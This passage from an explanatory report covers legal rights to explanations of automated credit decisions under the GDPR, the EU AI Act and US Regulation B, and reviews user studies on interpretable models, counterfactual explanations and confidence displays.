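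The second Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result in their own case. Wachter and colleagues had thought this binding right was missing, and had found no explicit link between the right to information and the right to contest a decision. The court held that the main purpose of the information is to enable people to contest decisions.

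The court then set out what the explanation should contain:

- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The complexity of the model is no excuse.
- The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

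The last point supports Wachter and colleagues' view that counterfactuals suit the GDPR. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also mentions it as a possible way to meet the requirements. But the court left the Austrian court to decide whether such information was enough in this case.

A single counterfactual might not meet the second requirement. For example, the explanations for white law students left out race, even though the network used it. A lender that relies on counterfactuals should therefore also list all the data its model uses.

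Explanations based on a second, simpler model might also fail to meet the "actually applied" requirement, since that model may reach its answers differently from the black box. The court did not discuss such explanations, but the agency's conflicting scores raised a similar problem. The court held that if the real assessment differed from the one the woman received, the agency had to explain the real one.

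Publishing a transparent model might not satisfy the court either. The loan rule is a short formula, but many applicants would struggle to use it. The lender could instead write that it considered only income and debt, that a thousand of debt counted twice as much as a thousand of income, and that it would have approved the loan if the debt had been 10 or the income 50. If the lender used a neural network, it could still list the data and give the two counterfactuals, but the relative importance of income and debt might differ between applicants.

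A lender that considers its model a trade secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

The judgment covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. The rule may not cover a lender whose staff make a real decision of their own and treat the score as one consideration among several.

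### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people request an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Leaseurope, the trade body for European leasing companies, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

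This right extends to decisions that a loan officer makes after considering the model's output. The officer would have to explain the refusal and what part the score played in it. A counterfactual for the model would cover only the score. If the officer would have refused the loan anyway because of an unverified payslip, telling the applicant that the model would have approved her with a debt of 10 would be misleading.

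It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those used for credit, to 2 December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended provision on dates, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right to an explanation should already apply.

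But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that its credit model does not count as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can therefore claim an explanation under Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in the Act, and that list already exists. Until a court or the Commission settles this, the GDPR gives applicants a firmer basis for requesting an explanation if the decision was automated.

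High-risk systems that are on the market before the Act's postponed rules take effect get a grace period, which lasts until their design changes significantly. A lender that keeps an old scoring model might argue that the grace period also exempts it from Article 86. That would give the lender a reason not to replace the model, even with a more transparent one.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

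In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't score enough points. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be the ones the lender used, and more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable as a reason.

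The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. In the additive loan model, the refused applicant's income of 40 contributes −0.2 to the score and her debt of 15 contributes −0.6. Suppose applicants who only just get a loan average +0.1 on each factor. Her points are then 0.3 below that average for income and 0.7 below it for debt, so the lender would list her debt first, then her income.

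Both reasons are accurate, but the second could mislead her, because under this model no rise in income alone would get her the loan. The American rules do not require the lender to tell her so, or to add that a debt of 5 would have been enough.

The lender needs a post hoc method to find the reasons for a neural network's decision, and two reasonable methods may rank the factors differently. The lender then has to defend its claim that the reasons it lists are the actual ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

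None of these American or European rules requires a transparent model, but using one makes them easier to follow. A lender that can read its model can work out the reasons, the data used and the counterfactuals without having to defend a separate explanation method.

### Whether people use readable models better

A lender can comply with all these rules and still leave people no better able to understand or use its decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions.

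The people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its price estimates, but they were no more likely to follow those estimates when doing so would have improved their own. The model badly mispriced some unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

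This result counts against the assumption that anyone who can read a model will catch its errors. It does not refute Rudin's examples, in which specialists found faults by studying a model and its data for a long time. The participants in the experiment were not estate agents and spent little time on each apartment. A loan officer who handles dozens of applications a day may have more in common with them than with Rudin's specialists.

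*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared readable models with black boxes in two areas of public policy. Participants were asked to anticipate a model's output, identify its most important feature and say how well they thought they understood it. They understood the black boxes as well as the readable models. The researchers suggest that readable models are harder to understand than their supporters assume, and that extra information can confuse people.

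A lender therefore can't assume that its staff will understand a model just because it is simple. It can test staff by hiding the model's answers for 20 past applications and asking them to predict each one. It should include several cases that the model got wrong and ask whether they would have overruled it, because the apartment experiments show that people can predict a model's answers well and still fail to correct its mistakes.

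### What people learn from counterfactuals

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which give a feature as the reason for a decision. They showed 127 volunteers the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some volunteers received counterfactuals, others received causal explanations, and a control group received no real explanation. The volunteers then predicted the system's decisions in new cases.

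Counterfactuals made these predictions more accurate than no explanation did, but no more accurate than causal explanations did. But people found counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more, so a lender that chose between the two by asking customers which they preferred would pick counterfactuals. Participants also understood explanations about categories, such as whether someone had eaten, more easily than explanations about quantities. This matters for loans because income and debt are quantities.

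The causal explanations resemble the reasons American lenders have to give. On this evidence, people may learn as much about a simple model from such reasons as from counterfactuals. But the experiment did not test whether people could use either kind of explanation to get a better decision. For that purpose, a figure such as a debt of 10 should be more useful than the word "debt".

An experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, comes closer to this because its participants could act on the explanations. They played a game in which they had to find out which plants made imaginary aliens thrive. After making their choices, they received counterfactuals showing what would have worked better. Those who received the closest counterfactuals learned more than those who received plausible ones, which were further from their own choices.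 The two groups did not differ in how they rated the experience.

This is evidence against always choosing counterfactuals that resemble the existing data, as several search methods do. But the players lost little when an attempt failed, and they could try again at once. An applicant may need a year to pay off enough debt, so a plausible counterfactual, or one with some margin, could still be better for her even if it teaches her less about the model.

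The evidence supports giving applicants some kind of specific explanation, but it gives them little reason to prefer a full formula. A counterfactual is the natural choice for those who want to reapply. The drink-driving and alien experiments did not involve real applications, so they can't show how many people would make the suggested change or get a loan afterwards. A lender could find out by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive either reasons or counterfactuals, then comparing how many in each group it later approves and how many of those repay.

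### How judges and therapists use counterfactuals

Professional users usually want to know whether to accept the model's advice about someone else. In *"If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting American state judges to think aloud while considering advice from a pretrial risk score. The advice included counterfactuals showing how the score would change if something about the defendant were different.

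At first, the eight judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual person before them. The counterfactuals did not change any of their decisions. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the misunderstanding is serious, because a judge who reads "with two earlier arrests, the score would be higher" might briefly believe that the defendant has two earlier arrests.

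In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023), seven therapists and ten lay people rated how well stroke patients moved, with advice from a model that was sometimes wrong. Both groups relied too much on the wrong advice, but counterfactuals reduced this overreliance by 21% compared with explanations that highlighted the most important features. Therapists benefited more from counterfactuals than lay people did, and were misled less with either kind of explanation.

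The therapists may have benefited because they could compare the counterfactual with what they saw. If the model rates a movement as poor and the counterfactual describes a better one that looks just like the patient's, the therapist has reason to doubt the rating. A judge can't check a risk score this way, since nobody can observe whether a defendant will be arrested next year. Loan officers have the same problem, except when a counterfactual reveals an error in the applicant's record.

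### Whether people act on uncertainty

A professional user could also be shown the model's confidence in each prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked online workers to judge from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final answers were no more accurate. Cases that were difficult for the model were often difficult for the workers too, so they had no better answer to replace its advice with. A list of each feature's contribution did not improve trust in this way.

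Later results were more favourable. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments in which people made better decisions with uncertainty estimates calibrated for individual cases than with the model's predictions alone. The benefit held for several ways of presenting the uncertainty.

Expressing uncertainty in words can also help people use a model's answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a language model. When the model's answers included first-person expressions of uncertainty, participants agreed with it less and got more answers right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect.

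Adding explanations to a confidence score may undo part of its benefit. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions. People who saw a model's advice and its confidence did better than people or the model alone. Adding explanations didn't improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong.

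The evidence for giving loan officers a well-calibrated confidence figure is stronger than the evidence for giving them a counterfactual or a view of the model's weights. The figure helps most when the officer has information the model lacks, for instance from a conversation with the applicant. A wrong figure can do harm, because an officer who sees near-certainty has less reason to look at the file.

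Participants in these experiments saw a single measure of confidence, not separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A lender could test whether loan officers would use the distinction by giving half of them both estimates and the other half only the total, then comparing which cases each group investigates further.

Applicants might also benefit from a counterfactual with a note about its uncertainty, such as "we have seen only four customers like this". The note could lead applicants to aim for a safer target or discourage them from trying. The experiments on confidence scores don't show which effect would be larger.

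### What developers and auditors need

People who build models also make mistakes in reading them, despite their training. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 others. The participants used two tools, one that displays the curves of an additive model and one that explains black boxes by estimating each feature's contribution to a prediction. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed.

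A developer who has learned to read the curves can still find faults that no counterfactual would reveal, such as a risk that falls where it should rise. The graduate students' results with CLUE suggest that explanations of uncertainty could also help developers see where a model is unsure. These findings support giving developers curves, counterfactuals and explanations of uncertainty, along with training in how to read them.

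An auditor needs access to the model and can't rely on the lender's explanations, because a lender with something to hide can manipulate or cherry-pick its counterfactuals. The GDPR already gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their work, and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires companies to show them trade secrets that bear on a person's request.

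An auditor can read how a transparent model uses age or income and then check a sample of decisions against the model. She can run her own tests on a black box, but she can't be sure that they include the cases it gets wrong. The experiments on crowd workers, judges and therapists don't show how often transparency would help real auditors find a fault, and the data scientists' mistakes suggest that some auditors would misread even a transparent model.
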